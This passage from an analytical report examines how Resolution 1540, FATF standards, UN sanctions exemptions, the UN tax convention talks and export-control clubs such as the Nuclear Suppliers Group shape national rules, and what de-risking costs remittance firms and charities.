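The objection is that the same few officials also have to handle other problems. José Javier De La Gasca, who chaired the 1540 Committee in 2024, told the UNICRI journal in a national capacity that Ecuador, his own country, faced drug trafficking, related crime and the spread of small arms. He also suspected that many states see Resolution 1540 as one more constraint on trade. The Stimson Center reports that low-capacity states struggle to set priorities among overlapping treaties, resolutions and export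 rules. The committee gives all parts of the resolution equal weight and has no method for ranking risks, so governments tend to work on what they already care about or what donors will fund.

Nobody has good figures on how much police or customs time this diverts, but the grids have so many blanks that some governments have probably diverted very little. A state that ignores the duty may lose little of that time, but it remains a weak link.

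The weak-link argument is strongest for criminal law. A ban on private weapons work is easy to pass, and every country needs one to prosecute or extradite a dealer. The argument is also strong for controls at busy ports and wherever sensitive materials exist. It gives a landlocked country with almost no chemical industry much less reason to build a full licensing office before it has enough ordinary customs officers.

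The dissertation on resolution 1540 recommends focusing first on high-risk countries, or on the most important duties within each country, as a step towards full implementation. Similarly, under the FATF's new criteria, the standards still apply to everyone, but the threat of listing falls mainly on larger financial systems. This approach would be harder for the 1540 Committee because it would have to rank states by risk, and any one of its fifteen members could object to the ranking.

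## Harm to bank customers, charities and civil society

The FATF's pressure on governments works largely through banks, and a bank can protect itself by dropping customers instead of checking them. The FATF's *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) defines de-risking as ending or restricting business with customers, or whole categories of them, to avoid risk rather than manage it. Under the FATF's "risk-based approach", a bank is supposed to judge each case and check more thoroughly where the risk is greater, but dropping a whole category of customers is often cheaper.

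### Why a bank drops honest customers

Suppose a large bank holds accounts for 20 small banks in one country. (The figures are invented.) Nineteen are honest and one launders money, but the large bank does not know which. Basic checks cost $25,000 a year per account and miss the launderer. Thorough checks cost $70,000 per account and find it. A bank that relies on basic checks has a 1 per cent chance each year of a $100 million fine, an expected cost of $1 million a year.

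| The bank's choice | Yearly result if each account earns $60,000 | Yearly result if each account earns $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all 20, with basic checks | Loses $300,000 | Gains $1.5 million |
| Check all 20 thoroughly and drop the culprit | Loses $260,000 | Gains $1.45 million |
| Drop all 20 | Nothing | Nothing |

The bank leaves the poorer market because it would lose money there whichever checks it used, even though 95 per cent of its customers there are honest. It stays in the richer market. If the government then doubles the fine, the bank would earn only $500,000 in the richer market with basic checks, so it switches to thorough ones, as the government hoped. In the poorer market, the higher fine only gives the bank another reason to leave.

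The calculation leaves out an account's value to the people who depend on it. A family that can no longer receive money from a relative abroad may lose far more than the bank saves.

Some large banks also left countries merely because their competitors had. In interviews for the World Bank's *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015), some said they feared being "the last man standing" in a country that others had left.

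### How many banking links have gone

The best data come from SWIFT's payment messages. Analysts count "active correspondents", meaning foreign banks that exchanged at least one message with a country's banks during the year. They count a bank once for each pair of countries it connects. The Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, found that the number of active correspondents fell by 15.5 per cent from 2011 to the end of 2017, and by 23 per cent for dollar payments (reported in ABA Banking Journal's *Basel*, 2018).

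The decline continued. The table uses figures from CPMI (2023), a central bankers' committee on payment systems.

| Region | Change in active correspondents abroad, 2011–22 | Number left in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Melanesia | −63% | 564 |
| Polynesia | −54% | 292 |
| Caribbean | −52% | 1,596 |
| Micronesia | −44% | 23 |
| Eastern Africa | −38% | 2,763 |
| Northern Europe | −36% | 18,427 |
| Northern America | −19% | 8,709 |

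Northern Europe lost almost as large a share of its banking links as Eastern Africa, so fear of dirty money in poor countries can't explain the whole decline. But Northern Europe has more links than it needs, whereas the average country in Micronesia exchanged payments directly with only three or four others in 2022.

Few countries have lost access to cross-border payments altogether. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) used data on deposits between banks to estimate which countries could still pay each other. In 2018 about 14 per cent of country pairs had a direct link, and another 80 per cent could route payments through one or two other countries. Banks in eight places could not receive payments by any of these routes, and four Pacific islands could not send them either. For most countries, the more likely harm is that payments pass through more banks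 and perhaps cost more.

### Rules or profits?

The World Bank surveyed 110 banking authorities, 20 large international banks and 170 smaller ones. Respondents that had seen links between banks end could give more than one reason.

| Reason for ending a link | Large banks | Smaller banks |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about money laundering or terrorist financing | 95% | 19% |
| Too little profit | 80% | 46% |
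| The other bank's country was on a FATF or similar list, or faced countermeasures | 75% | 4% |

The smaller banks may not know why a large bank closed their accounts, because large banks do not always give a reason. Large banks also have a motive to blame regulation for a commercial decision. Some authorities told the World Bank that banks had stopped citing reorganization and started citing compliance costs, and it was unclear whether the real reasons had changed. In a 2017 Financial Stability Board survey, about 40 per cent of banks cited a change in business strategy and 22 per cent cited compliance and reputation.

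Rice and von Peter compared countries' losses of correspondent banks between 2012 and 2018 instead of relying on banks' explanations. Countries that the FATF had repeatedly named as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondents. Short spells on the FATF's list of monitored countries had little or no effect. Corruption also predicted losses, while growth and trade protected against them. The analysis is preliminary, and it can't fully separate the effect of a listing from that of the weak controls that led to it.

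The Pacific evidence is mixed too. The IMF paper *Challenges in Correspondent Banking in the Small States of the Pacific* (Alwazir, Jamaludin and colleagues, 2017) found that weak compliance with the rules contributed to banks' withdrawal. A later diagnostic study, described in the World Bank's *Safeguarding Financial Lifelines in the Pacific* (2025), found that the small size of these markets mattered more.

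The FATF's own study concluded that the main driver of de-risking is profitability, not rules against money laundering. But the study also says that compliance costs reduce profits, so the rules can make an account unprofitable. In the invented example, the poorer market would earn the bank $1.2 million a year without checks or fines. The standards, and the fines that governments attach to them, are probably a contributing cause of de-risking almost everywhere and a major one in small or badly supervised markets, but nobody has credibly estimated how much they contribute.

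### Somali remittance firms

Somalia had almost no working banks after its government collapsed in 1991, so families relied on money transfer firms. Remittances were worth more than a quarter of the country's GDP, according to a 2015 aid agency report that Rice and von Peter cite. The firms needed bank accounts in the countries where migrants lived.

In 2013 Barclays told some 250 money transfer firms in Britain that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the largest firm serving Somalia. It won a temporary court order that November and settled with Barclays the next year. In 2014 an American regulator ordered Merchants Bank of California, which handled most of the money sent from the United States to Somalia, to improve its checks. In February 2015 the bank closed the accounts of its Somali money transfer firms.

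No FATF text required either bank to do this. The more immediate pressure came from national regulators and from penalties such as the one HSBC had paid in 2012. But those regulators were enforcing laws that put the FATF's standards into effect, and Somalia had no supervisor whose assurances a foreign bank could trust.

The US Government Accountability Office later interviewed twelve money transfer firms and reported in 2018 that all had lost bank accounts over the previous decade. All four that served Somalia had begun moving money outside the banking system, for example by sending couriers with cash. Remittances seem to have avoided the collapse that aid agencies had feared, but they became harder for the authorities to trace, even though the standards are meant to make tracing easier.

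The problem went well beyond Somalia. Nearly half of the money transfer firms in a World Bank survey had lost at least one account in the past year, according to the Center for Global Development. Firms without accounts used other firms, personal bank accounts or shipments of cash, according to the World Bank's *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking in the Remittance Market* (2015). Only 82 firms answered the survey, and those with a grievance were probably the most likely to reply. A licence may have given firms so little protection because many banks doubted the official supervision that came with it. Only 52 per cent of banks thought that supervision sufficient, while 85 per cent of the governments that replied thought banks could rely on it.

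### Charities and their banks

The Charity & Security Network, an American coalition of non-profits, published the best-known survey of charities' access to banks in 2017. The survey covered 305 American charities that worked abroad, chosen at random from tax filings. Two-thirds had had some difficulty with banking. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, affecting 37 per cent, while about 6 per cent had lost an account. Some 42 per cent had resorted to carrying cash.

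This is stronger evidence than the remittance survey because the sample was random. But the two-thirds figure includes charities that faced only higher fees or extra paperwork, and there was no comparison group of small businesses sending money to the same places. Delays can still do a lot of damage, for example if money for winter fuel arrives in spring.

Banks seem less worried about charities than about money transfer firms. In the World Bank's 2015 survey, 13 of the 15 large banks that cited high-risk customers named money transfer firms, and three named charities.

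### Recommendation 8 and the "particularly vulnerable" charity

The FATF's standards also affect charities through national law. In a Special Recommendation of October 2001, the FATF described non-profit organizations as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists and asked countries to ensure that nobody could misuse them. Some charities had funded Al-Qaida, but the FATF had published no evidence that charities in general were riskier than shops or import firms. The Special Recommendation became Recommendation 8 in 2012.

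A government could satisfy such wording by controlling every association in the country. In a 2012 report for the Transnational Institute and Statewatch, Ben Hayes found that evaluators had given only five of the 159 countries they graded on this standard the top mark. Two of the five were Egypt under Hosni Mubarak and Tunisia under Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, both known for restricting associations.

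The FATF dropped the phrase in June 2016. Under the revised text, reprinted in FATF (2012), countries should review their laws only for non-profits they have identified as vulnerable, and apply "focused and proportionate measures" to those. A village sports club should therefore face no special controls.

After the rewording, the FATF's 2021 study found that most countries had still not properly assessed the risks in their non-profit sector. In November 2023 the FATF revised the standard again because countries were misreading it and imposing disproportionate measures, according to its *Mitigating Unintended Consequences*. The FATF kept the main principle but stated it more firmly, and it updated its guidance on good and bad practice.

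### Governments that cited the standard

Governments have used the FATF's name to justify measures that it did not ask for. Three cases show different degrees of influence.

In July 2020 the anti-money-laundering office in Serbia's finance ministry asked banks for the records of 20 people and 37 organizations, many of them journalists and human rights groups. Officials defended the request by citing FATF standards on non-profits. Those standards call for measures based on risk, but officials never showed why critics of the government were a terrorist financing risk, so the standards seem to have been a pretext.

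In December 2020 Türkiye's parliament passed a law on financing weapons of mass destruction, but only six of its 43 articles concerned that subject. Others increased inspections of associations and let the interior minister suspend their officials during terrorism prosecutions. The FATF had found serious gaps in Turkish law a year earlier, so its pressure probably explains the timing and some of the content. But the government also added powers it wanted anyway, and the lack of an agreed definition of terrorism made those powers even broader.

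Nicaragua's government presented its 2022 law on non-profits as a way to meet the FATF's standards, and by that autumn it had closed more than 2,000 organizations. It had started closing critical groups in 2018, after mass protests, so the standards did not cause the crackdown. In October 2022 the FATF took Nicaragua off the grey list after the country completed its action plan, but said it was strongly concerned about the misuse of FATF standards against non-profits.

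In all three cases the government had its own reasons to restrict its critics and would probably have found another justification. The FATF still bears some responsibility. In a 2021 study, it acknowledged that evaluation reports had largely omitted abuses linked to its standards, even when credible sources had widely reported them. Evaluators also did not consistently check whether controls disrupted legitimate charities. A government was therefore unlikely to lose marks for controlling associations too tightly, although it could lose them for weak controls.

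### The FATF's repairs

The study began in February 2021 and covered de-risking, financial exclusion, the undue targeting of non-profits and the curtailment of human rights. RUSI's *Good Intentions* predicted that the study would point to reforms the FATF would be unwilling to make. This prediction was too pessimistic, at least about the text of the standards.

One finding about people without bank accounts was that the standards required stricter checks when risks were high but only allowed lighter checks when risks were low, with warnings attached. A cautious regulator would naturally demand full identity documents from everyone, including a farm worker opening an account to hold a few dollars.

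In February 2025 the FATF changed Recommendation 1 to correct this (FATF, 2025). Countries must now allow and encourage simplified checks where risks are lower. Supervisors must take account of the safeguards a bank already has, so that they don't push it into excessive checks. The FATF also no longer treats opening an account remotely as an example of potentially higher risk if the bank has suitable safeguards.

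These changes address the rules governments write for banks, but they do little to reduce banks' fear of fines and do not make small markets more profitable.

### The humanitarian exemption

Asset freezes caused a different problem for aid agencies working in territory controlled by a group under sanctions. These agencies may have to pay local taxes, rent or port fees, and some of that money could reach the group. Before December 2022, only a few UN sanctions programmes exempted such payments.

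The Council exempted payments and goods needed for humanitarian aid or basic human needs from UN asset freezes in resolution 2664, adopted on 9 December 2022 with fourteen votes in favour and India abstaining. The exemption covers UN agencies, the Red Cross and many non-governmental organizations, along with their contractors. It is part of a Chapter VII decision, so it has the same legal force as the freezes. The exemption was originally limited to two years for the sanctions on Al-Qaida and the Islamic State, but the Council removed that limit in resolution 2761 of December 2024.

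The June 2026 revision of Recommendation 6 adds the exemption to what FATF evaluators assess. Countries must comply with both resolutions and with resolution 2615, an earlier exemption for Afghanistan, according to The Statesman's *FATF revises terror-funding sanctions rules, brings humanitarian exemptions into focus*. For twenty years a state could get a bad grade for freezing too little, and it can now also be marked down if its freezes block aid.

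The Council's exemption covers asset freezes that the Council or its committees impose, but not those that governments decide on themselves under resolution 1373. It also does not change national laws that make it a crime to support a terrorist group. An agency that is exempt under UN sanctions can therefore still risk prosecution in a donor country.

### What has helped

Changing the law has worked best where the law was the obstacle. Eleven days after the Security Council adopted resolution 2664, the United States issued matching licences for its own sanctions. These licences gave aid agencies and their banks permission they previously had to request case by case. In Nigeria, campaigners used the FATF's narrower wording on charities to argue that the country's rules were too broad, and a 2022 law stopped subjecting non-profits to the same money-laundering checks as casinos and estate agents.

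However, an exemption allows banks to process aid payments but does not require them to. The Security Council exempted aid to Afghanistan from its sanctions in December 2021, but over the following year the UN still flew in about $1.8 billion in cash because ordinary transfers were unreliable. This was partly because the Afghan central bank's reserves abroad had been frozen, so the same exemption might have helped more in another country.

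Guidance has a weaker record. The FATF said in 2014 that banks should not drop whole classes of customers, but the number of correspondent banks kept falling for at least eight more years. FIN-FSA notes that the FATF repeated the message in October 2026. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that participants at an industry and government summit that month still concluded that legal uncertainty "breeds caution and de-risking".

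It is too soon to judge the 2025 and 2026 revisions, and judging them may remain difficult because the central banks' annual review of correspondent links ended with the data for 2022. No continuing public series shows whether banks are returning.

The most direct remedy is to make serving these countries more worthwhile for banks. Eight Pacific countries have joined a $77 million project, financed by the World Bank, that includes emergency support and a study of a shared payments system, which does not exist yet. Tuvalu's payments are too few to interest a big bank, but they might be worth handling if combined with those of Fiji, Samoa and others. Australia went further in 2025 by guaranteeing up to A$2 billion of ANZ's Pacific business, and the bank promised to stay in the region for at least ten years. Such a guarantee can keep a bank in place without weakening any checks, but the islands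 need a rich neighbour willing to provide it.

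## Whether standards weaken as membership widens

A standard is diluted when negotiators make it less strict, narrower or less precise to suit more participants. For example, during the drafting of resolution 1540, the other permanent members dropped a call to interdict suspicious shipments to win China's agreement. Only five governments were formally bargaining at that point, so a small group can dilute a text too, but each extra participant may bring another objection. The FATF also made its standards milder when it narrowed its rules on charities and told countries to allow simpler checks on low-risk bank customers, though that is not necessarily dilution.

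A vague standard may have been vague from the start rather than weakened in negotiation. In October 2025 the delegates leading UN talks on a global tax convention published a first draft. *Towards a UN Framework Convention on Tax Cooperation* (Hongler, 2025) criticized the draft's provisions for lacking precision. Governments had not yet bargained over that wording, so they had no stricter version to weaken.

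Weak enforcement is a separate problem from weaker standards. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of world trade rules, distinguishes what states agree to do from how much they cooperate in practice. The FATF's standards are as strict as before, though most countries have satisfactory laws and unsatisfactory results under them.

Corrections are the hardest changes to tell apart from dilution. States that were absent from the drafting may ask for changes because they want to escape a duty or because they have found a mistake. The FATF, for example, narrowed the scope of its standard on charities, but inspecting village sports clubs had done little to stop terrorism. A reasonable test is whether the change makes the rule worse at achieving its purpose, though governments often disagree about the purpose too.

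### Two theories about breadth and depth

If every state has to agree, the least willing one sets the standard, because it can refuse anything stricter. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 that agreements that start with few members will therefore tend to become deeper than those that start with many. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven states, ranked from the one that wants the strictest limit on pollution to the one that wants the loosest. If all eleven join and vote on one limit, they choose the one the sixth state prefers, because it is in the middle. If only the first five join, they choose the limit the third state prefers, which is much stricter. The group can admit the others later, as they become willing to accept that limit.

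Gilligan objects that this argument depends on every member having the same limit. Suppose two states have agreed to cut their pollution sharply and a third is reluctant. Letting the first two pollute more would not make the treaty more attractive to the third, which wants a lenient limit for itself.

His numerical example has five states. Without a treaty, four of them emit one unit of pollution each and the fifth emits two, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four reduces the total to about 3.5. If the fifth joins with a lenient limit of its own, the total falls to about 2.2. The fifth state cuts its pollution by only a third, but the others value that cut enough that three of them agree to cut much further than they would have without it.

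The model makes the fifth state's choice artificially easy. No treaty takes effect unless every invited state accepts, so the fifth cannot stay out and still benefit from the others' cuts, though it would prefer to. Real governments often have that option. Different duties for different states also take longer to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* points out that offering every state the same terms ignores how much harder compliance is for some than for others, while tailoring the terms through many bilateral deals multiplies the work of reaching agreement.

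Both theories fit some real agreements. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals allowed different levels of pollution and gave developing countries about ten extra years to comply, and nearly every state joined. The euro needs a single monetary policy, so the European Union set entry conditions and left some members outside.

### Five states and three procedures

Suppose five states that want to stop smuggling are negotiating what share of risky shipments customs officers must inspect. State A would accept up to 90 per cent, B up to 70, C up to 50, D up to 30 and E up to 10. Each state handles 100 risky shipments a year and inspects only as many as an agreement requires.

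| Procedure | Resulting rule | Inspections, out of 500 shipments | Lowest rate in any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five negotiate at once, by consensus | 10% for all five | 50 | 10% |
| A, B and C form a club and admit only states that accept its level | 50% for three states | 150 | 0% |
| The club reopens its text and all five agree by consensus | 10% for all five | 50 | 10% |

The club inspects three times as many shipments as the universal agreement. A stricter rule would not increase the club's total, because a 70 per cent rule would lose C and reduce the total to 140. But D and E inspect nothing, and a smuggler who can choose any port will use theirs. If the danger depends mainly on the weakest port, even a 10 per cent rule for everyone may be worth more than a strict rule for three states.

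When the club reopens its text, A, B and C give up 120 inspections, while D and E add only 20. A, B and C have good reason to refuse the change, and a consensus rule lets them block it. Reopening a club's text therefore weakens it mainly when the members badly want more signatures, or when their old agreement will lapse if the talks fail.

If each state instead accepted the highest duty it could tolerate, as in Gilligan's approach, the total would be 250, although E would still inspect only 10 per cent. A Chapter VII decision could also reach 250 by requiring every state to inspect 50 per cent, but only if neither D nor E had a veto.

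The example treats willingness as fixed, which it rarely is. If A, B and C hold up D's exports until D meets their standard, D may decide that 50 per cent is acceptable. The total then rises to 200 without any change to the text.

### Why the FATF's standards grew stricter

The FATF works much like a club that can put pressure on D. As its reach spread from sixteen founders to most of the world, its rules came to cover more subjects and its evaluations became more demanding.

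This does not refute the theory that the least willing state sets the level, because most of the reluctant governments had no say in the final decision. New members must also accept the existing standards before they join, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended. Trade agreements may work in a similar way. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups settle for less in their first agreement because their preferences differ more, but they expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements.

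Letting only members draft the rules had drawbacks. Much of the added strictness is not applied in practice outside the membership. Mistakes such as the original wording on charities also lasted a long time, perhaps partly because the governments and charities they harmed could not vote on the text.

Giving every participant a veto creates a different problem, because any one of them can block an update to the rules. Kimberley Process participants cannot agree on a wider definition of conflict diamonds, and members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, have had similar trouble updating its control lists.

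### Tax rules move from the OECD to the UN

The OECD, a club of 38 mostly rich countries, has taken the lead in writing international tax rules for decades. Most of the multinationals those rules affect are based in its member countries. In 2016 it opened its work on tax avoidance to other governments through a body called the Inclusive Framework. In 2021 most participants backed a deal with two main parts. The first is a 15 per cent minimum tax on large multinationals. The second, which has stalled, would let countries tax some of the profits that foreign companies earn from local customers.

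The minimum tax has become weaker because of pressure from the United States, the club's most powerful member, not because poorer countries joined the talks. In January 2026 more than 145 jurisdictions agreed on a package of changes, according to IBFD's *UN Tax Convention Debates Intensify over Mutual Administrative Assistance*. The package exempted American multinationals from the tax's main cross-border rules. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention advances toward zero draft* (2026) argues that OECD countries were forced into this and gave up billions in revenue. The campaign group has a side in the dispute, but the exemption clearly weakens the tax.

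The argument over who should write the rules also continued after membership widened. Developing countries could attend and object, but many felt that the OECD still controlled the agenda. *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax* (Fabricius, 2026) quotes Logan Wort, a former head of the African Tax Administration Forum, who calls the Inclusive Framework a body "where we had a seat and no vote".

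In December 2022 Nigeria, acting for the African Group, proposed a General Assembly resolution to begin talks on tax cooperation at the UN. Two years later the Assembly set up a committee to draft a framework convention and two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on tax disputes. When the committee first met in February 2025, American delegates announced that the United States would reject the outcome and then walked out, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025).

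The remaining delegates spent most of that session arguing about how to vote. France, Italy, Malta, Czechia and the United Kingdom proposed deciding everything by consensus and lost 98 to 42, with 10 abstentions. Under the compromise that followed, delegates must try for consensus first. If they fail, the protocols need a two-thirds majority on matters of substance, but the convention needs only a simple majority. ICTD's *A decision on decision making and no disputes on dispute resolution* points out that these rules bind only the drafting committee, so a simple majority could write a different voting rule into the convention. It also notes that several developing countries outside Africa did not support simple majorities, so the African Group cannot rely on winning every vote.

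Singapore, arguing for consensus, warned that states would not widely adopt tax rules passed by a simple majority. The five-state example supports this. A majority would pass a 50 per cent rule, but D and E could refuse to sign, leaving the same 150 inspections that the club achieved. Ghana replied that consensus would continue to give developing countries little say in decisions. That argument is also strong, because when talks fail under consensus, the existing rules stay in place, and the OECD wrote most of them.

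### Which side wants the stricter text?

In the tax talks, many of the states asking for stronger duties are outside the OECD. The July 2026 draft would have governments "explore" joint approaches to taxing very rich people, but Fabricius reports that the African Group wants them to "develop and implement" such approaches. At the Nairobi session that began on 30 November, Zambia, speaking for the African Group, asked to replace "explore" with "adopt" in the article on harmful tax practices. Austria, Belgium, Mexico, Spain and Switzerland, all OECD members, opposed the change, according to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page the network updates during the talks.

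The positions are reversed on tax disputes. Many OECD countries want the protocol to offer binding arbitration, while African countries oppose it even as an option, according to IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026). Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that the supposed choice between depth and participation is too simple because depth has several dimensions. The tax talks support this argument, since each side wants strict duties where it expects to gain.

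The convention's central article has already become weaker and less precise. The United Nations' January draft, *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026), gave jurisdictions where companies create value, find markets or earn revenue "a right to tax" a share. The July draft requires only that a fair division of taxing rights "reflect the real economic contribution" of each jurisdiction. However, it also covers places where users or data are located and does not require a company to be physically present. The African Group now wants wording under which one factor, such as a market, is enough to justify a tax, which the January draft came close to providing.

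A revised draft followed on 16 November but left several of the most important questions open, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*. In Nairobi, Norway, Germany and Britain argued that an OECD-backed convention already covers much of the help that tax authorities would owe one another. Kenya replied that existing standards should meet those of the UN convention, not the other way round. On the fifth day, Ireland, speaking for the EU, called for optional protocols and for broad consensus in the body that will run the convention. The session is due to end on 10 December, and the final texts are due at the General Assembly in late 2027.

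### Who should write the rules?

Club drafting is easiest to defend when a rule needs a few particular states to work. A UN tax convention may raise little money if the United States and other home countries of multinationals refuse to join, however many governments vote for it. Clubs can also insist on a high standard without satisfying governments that profit from a low one. The FATF would probably have produced much weaker rules if the tax havens it listed in 2000 had held a veto.

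But club members also protect their own interests. Kenya complains that many countries had no part in writing the existing tax frameworks. A strict rule that takes revenue from those countries or shifts costs onto them is not better just because it is strict. The American exemption also shows that drafting rules in a club protects a standard only while the club's powerful members still want it.

The FATF has faced plenty of resentment but no comparable attempt to move its work to the UN. One likely reason is that few governments want to be seen opposing rules against terrorist financing, whereas many expect to gain revenue by changing who sets tax rules. A club that drafts rules dividing money or power is therefore more likely to have its authority challenged, even if it invites outsiders to its meetings.

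The EU's optional protocols could ease the conflict by letting states accept different duties, but they would also let a country sign the convention and avoid the part that costs it money. Wort thinks a strong protocol on services would be worth more to an African tax collector than all the convention's language on fairness, so making it optional could deny African governments much of what they are negotiating for.

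## Export-control and interdiction clubs that stayed outside the United Nations

The negotiators in Nairobi are trying to move the writing of tax rules from a club to the UN. Four clubs write most export controls on weapons technology, and none of them is based on a treaty or belongs to the UN. Governments outside these clubs have complained for decades, but nobody has begun a similar negotiation over export controls.

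All four work in much the same way. Members agree by consensus on lists of goods, software and technology that need an export licence. Each government then puts the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to approve a particular sale.

| Club | Began | Members | What its lists cover | Some states outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 | Nuclear material and equipment; industrial goods useful for making bombs | India, Israel, Pakistan |
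| Australia Group | 1985 | 43, counting the EU | Chemicals, germs and toxins, and equipment for making them | China, Pakistan, Russia |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 | Missiles, drones and their parts | China, Israel, Pakistan |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 | Conventional weapons; goods with both civilian and military uses | China, Israel, Pakistan |

India's nuclear test of 1974 showed that a country could turn technology supplied for peaceful purposes into a bomb. Seven supplier governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year. The Nuclear Suppliers Group recounts this history in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated.

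The Australia Group formed after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with ingredients from Western companies. The G7 launched the missile regime. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, Wassenaar replaced COCOM, a Cold War club that restricted sales to communist countries and had 17 members when they began planning its successor. Russia, once COCOM's main target, was a founding member of Wassenaar.

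### Why the members kept the clubs small

Members mainly argue that a few countries make most of the sensitive goods, so one uncooperative seller can undo the others' refusals, while a country with nothing to sell adds little to a ban. The Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore expects a new member to be able to supply listed goods, or at least to have them pass through its territory. This argument has weakened as the group has grown. By its own account, most of its members are now major importers of nuclear goods and could not run a complete nuclear fuel industry alone.

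Members also want secrecy. When one member refuses to sell an industrial item that could help make a bomb, it notifies the others, and they agree not to approve the same sale without consulting it first. The notice can reveal what that government knows about the buyer. The group says confidential meetings allow frank discussion and make consensus easier.

A club can also change its rules without waiting for parliaments to ratify them. In 2013 the Nuclear Suppliers Group finished a three-year review of its lists and published all 54 agreed changes. But the group was inactive from 1978 to 1991, and during that time Iraq bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to build listed equipment. The members did not write a second list covering such goods until 1992.

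Finally, members want to trust one another. The Nuclear Suppliers Group considers whether an applicant has working export controls and complies with the NPT or an equivalent treaty. That check is little help if a member's relations with the others collapse after it joins.

Many more governments use the clubs' control lists than belong to the clubs. Any government can declare that it will follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, though this gives it no say in them. China has never belonged to the Australia Group, but its 2002 list of controlled biological goods closely matched the group's, according to the International Export Control Observer (2006).

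EU law applies the missile regime's list in all 27 member states, nine of which are still waiting to join the regime. The *Implementation Progress Report 2025* from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) describes their exclusion as a "longstanding blockage".

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

Export licensing cannot stop a shipment that is already at sea. In December 2002, Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, but the United States let it go because no rule of international law prohibited the sale. President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003, and eleven governments agreed on its Statement of Interdiction Principles that September.

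A state joins by endorsing that statement. It promises to search suspicious ships that fly its own flag, to act against suspicious cargo in its ports, waters and airspace, and to seriously consider letting other states board its ships. The statement creates no new legal powers, and states promise to act only within their own laws and international law.

More than 100 governments have endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative, including Russia but not China or India. It grew faster than the export-control clubs partly because joining requires little. The initiative has no admission vote, secretariat or list to enforce, and governments can endorse it without ever intercepting a ship.

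The United States obtained firmer commitments by signing separate boarding agreements with eleven states, including Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Panama, which register a large share of the world's merchant ships. These agreements are binding and set out how to ask for consent to board, so they probably add more than dozens of endorsements from countries with few ships.

China objected to the call for interdiction in the draft of Security Council resolution 1540 because it could have given the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) the Council's approval and encouraged boardings that China considered unlawful. The other permanent members dropped the call, and paragraph 10 of the final text only "calls upon" states to take "cooperative action" against trafficking, consistent with their own laws and international law. This wording is vague enough that PSI members can cite it in support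 of their work and China can say that the Council never endorsed the PSI.

China later accepted inspections aimed at particular countries. Resolution 1803 of March 2008 called on states to inspect the cargo of two Iranian transport companies at their own airports and seaports if they had reasonable grounds for suspicion. States that carried out an inspection had to report it to the Council within five working days, according to a committee report by the UN Security Council (2009). In 2016 the Council went further and ordered states to inspect all North Korean cargo passing through their territory. It has never imposed a general duty to inspect cargo regardless of which country it comes from.

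### From a club's list to national law

In 2004 the Security Council left the clubs' lists out of resolution 1540, as Pakistan had wanted. Two and a half years later it made several of those lists binding on every UN member for sales to North Korea, and then for sales to Iran.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of goods made especially for nuclear use shows how this incorporation by reference works:

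1. The group's members agree on the list, and the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes it under the number INFCIRC/254. In 2006 the current edition was Revision 8 of Part 1.
2. On 13 October 2006, France sent the Council's president a list of nuclear goods. The UN gave it the number S/2006/814, as the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 13 October 2006 from the Permanent Representative of France* (2006) shows.
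3. The next day, in resolution 1718, the Council ordered all states to keep the listed goods from North Korea. The text, UN Security Council's *S/RES/1718 (2006)* (2006), gave a Council committee 14 days to make changes.
4. On 23 December the Council ordered states to withhold goods from Iran too. Paragraph 3 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1737 (2006)* (2006) identifies them by section number, such as "B.2" or "B.7", within that edition of the list.
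5. Governments put the ban into their own law. A later EU regulation on Iran, in the legal database Lexploria, refers directly to Part 1 "of the Nuclear Suppliers Group list".

A machine-parts firm in Italy could therefore need its government's permission to export because of wording that diplomats had agreed on in a closed meeting of suppliers. Through the same process, the rules also reached firms in countries that had never attended such a meeting.

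A second document, on missile technology, came from another club, the Missile Technology Control Regime, according to the United Nations' *List of items, materials, equipment, goods and technology related to ballistic missile* (2006). The Council treated the list of chemical and biological goods more cautiously. It asked the North Korea committee to take an initial list into account, and the committee issued a replacement on 1 November, according to Security Council Report's *S/2006/853* (2006).

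The Council kept control over how the clubs' lists applied to Iran. It chose which sections applied and exempted equipment for light-water reactors, the type Russia was building at Bushehr. It also named a particular edition of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, so the UN ban on sales to Iran did not change automatically when the group revised it. The Council had to substitute a newer edition in resolution 1929 of 2010. Fixing the edition protects countries outside the club from new duties it might suddenly create, but the binding list soon falls behind the technology.

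Every state has to apply these bans, but only to sales to one country. The Council has never required all states to use the clubs' lists for exports in general.

### The Iran lists return in September 2025

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Council ended its earlier sanctions resolutions but included a way to restore them. If a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the old resolutions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to prevent it. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so neither Russia nor China could block the sanctions' return.

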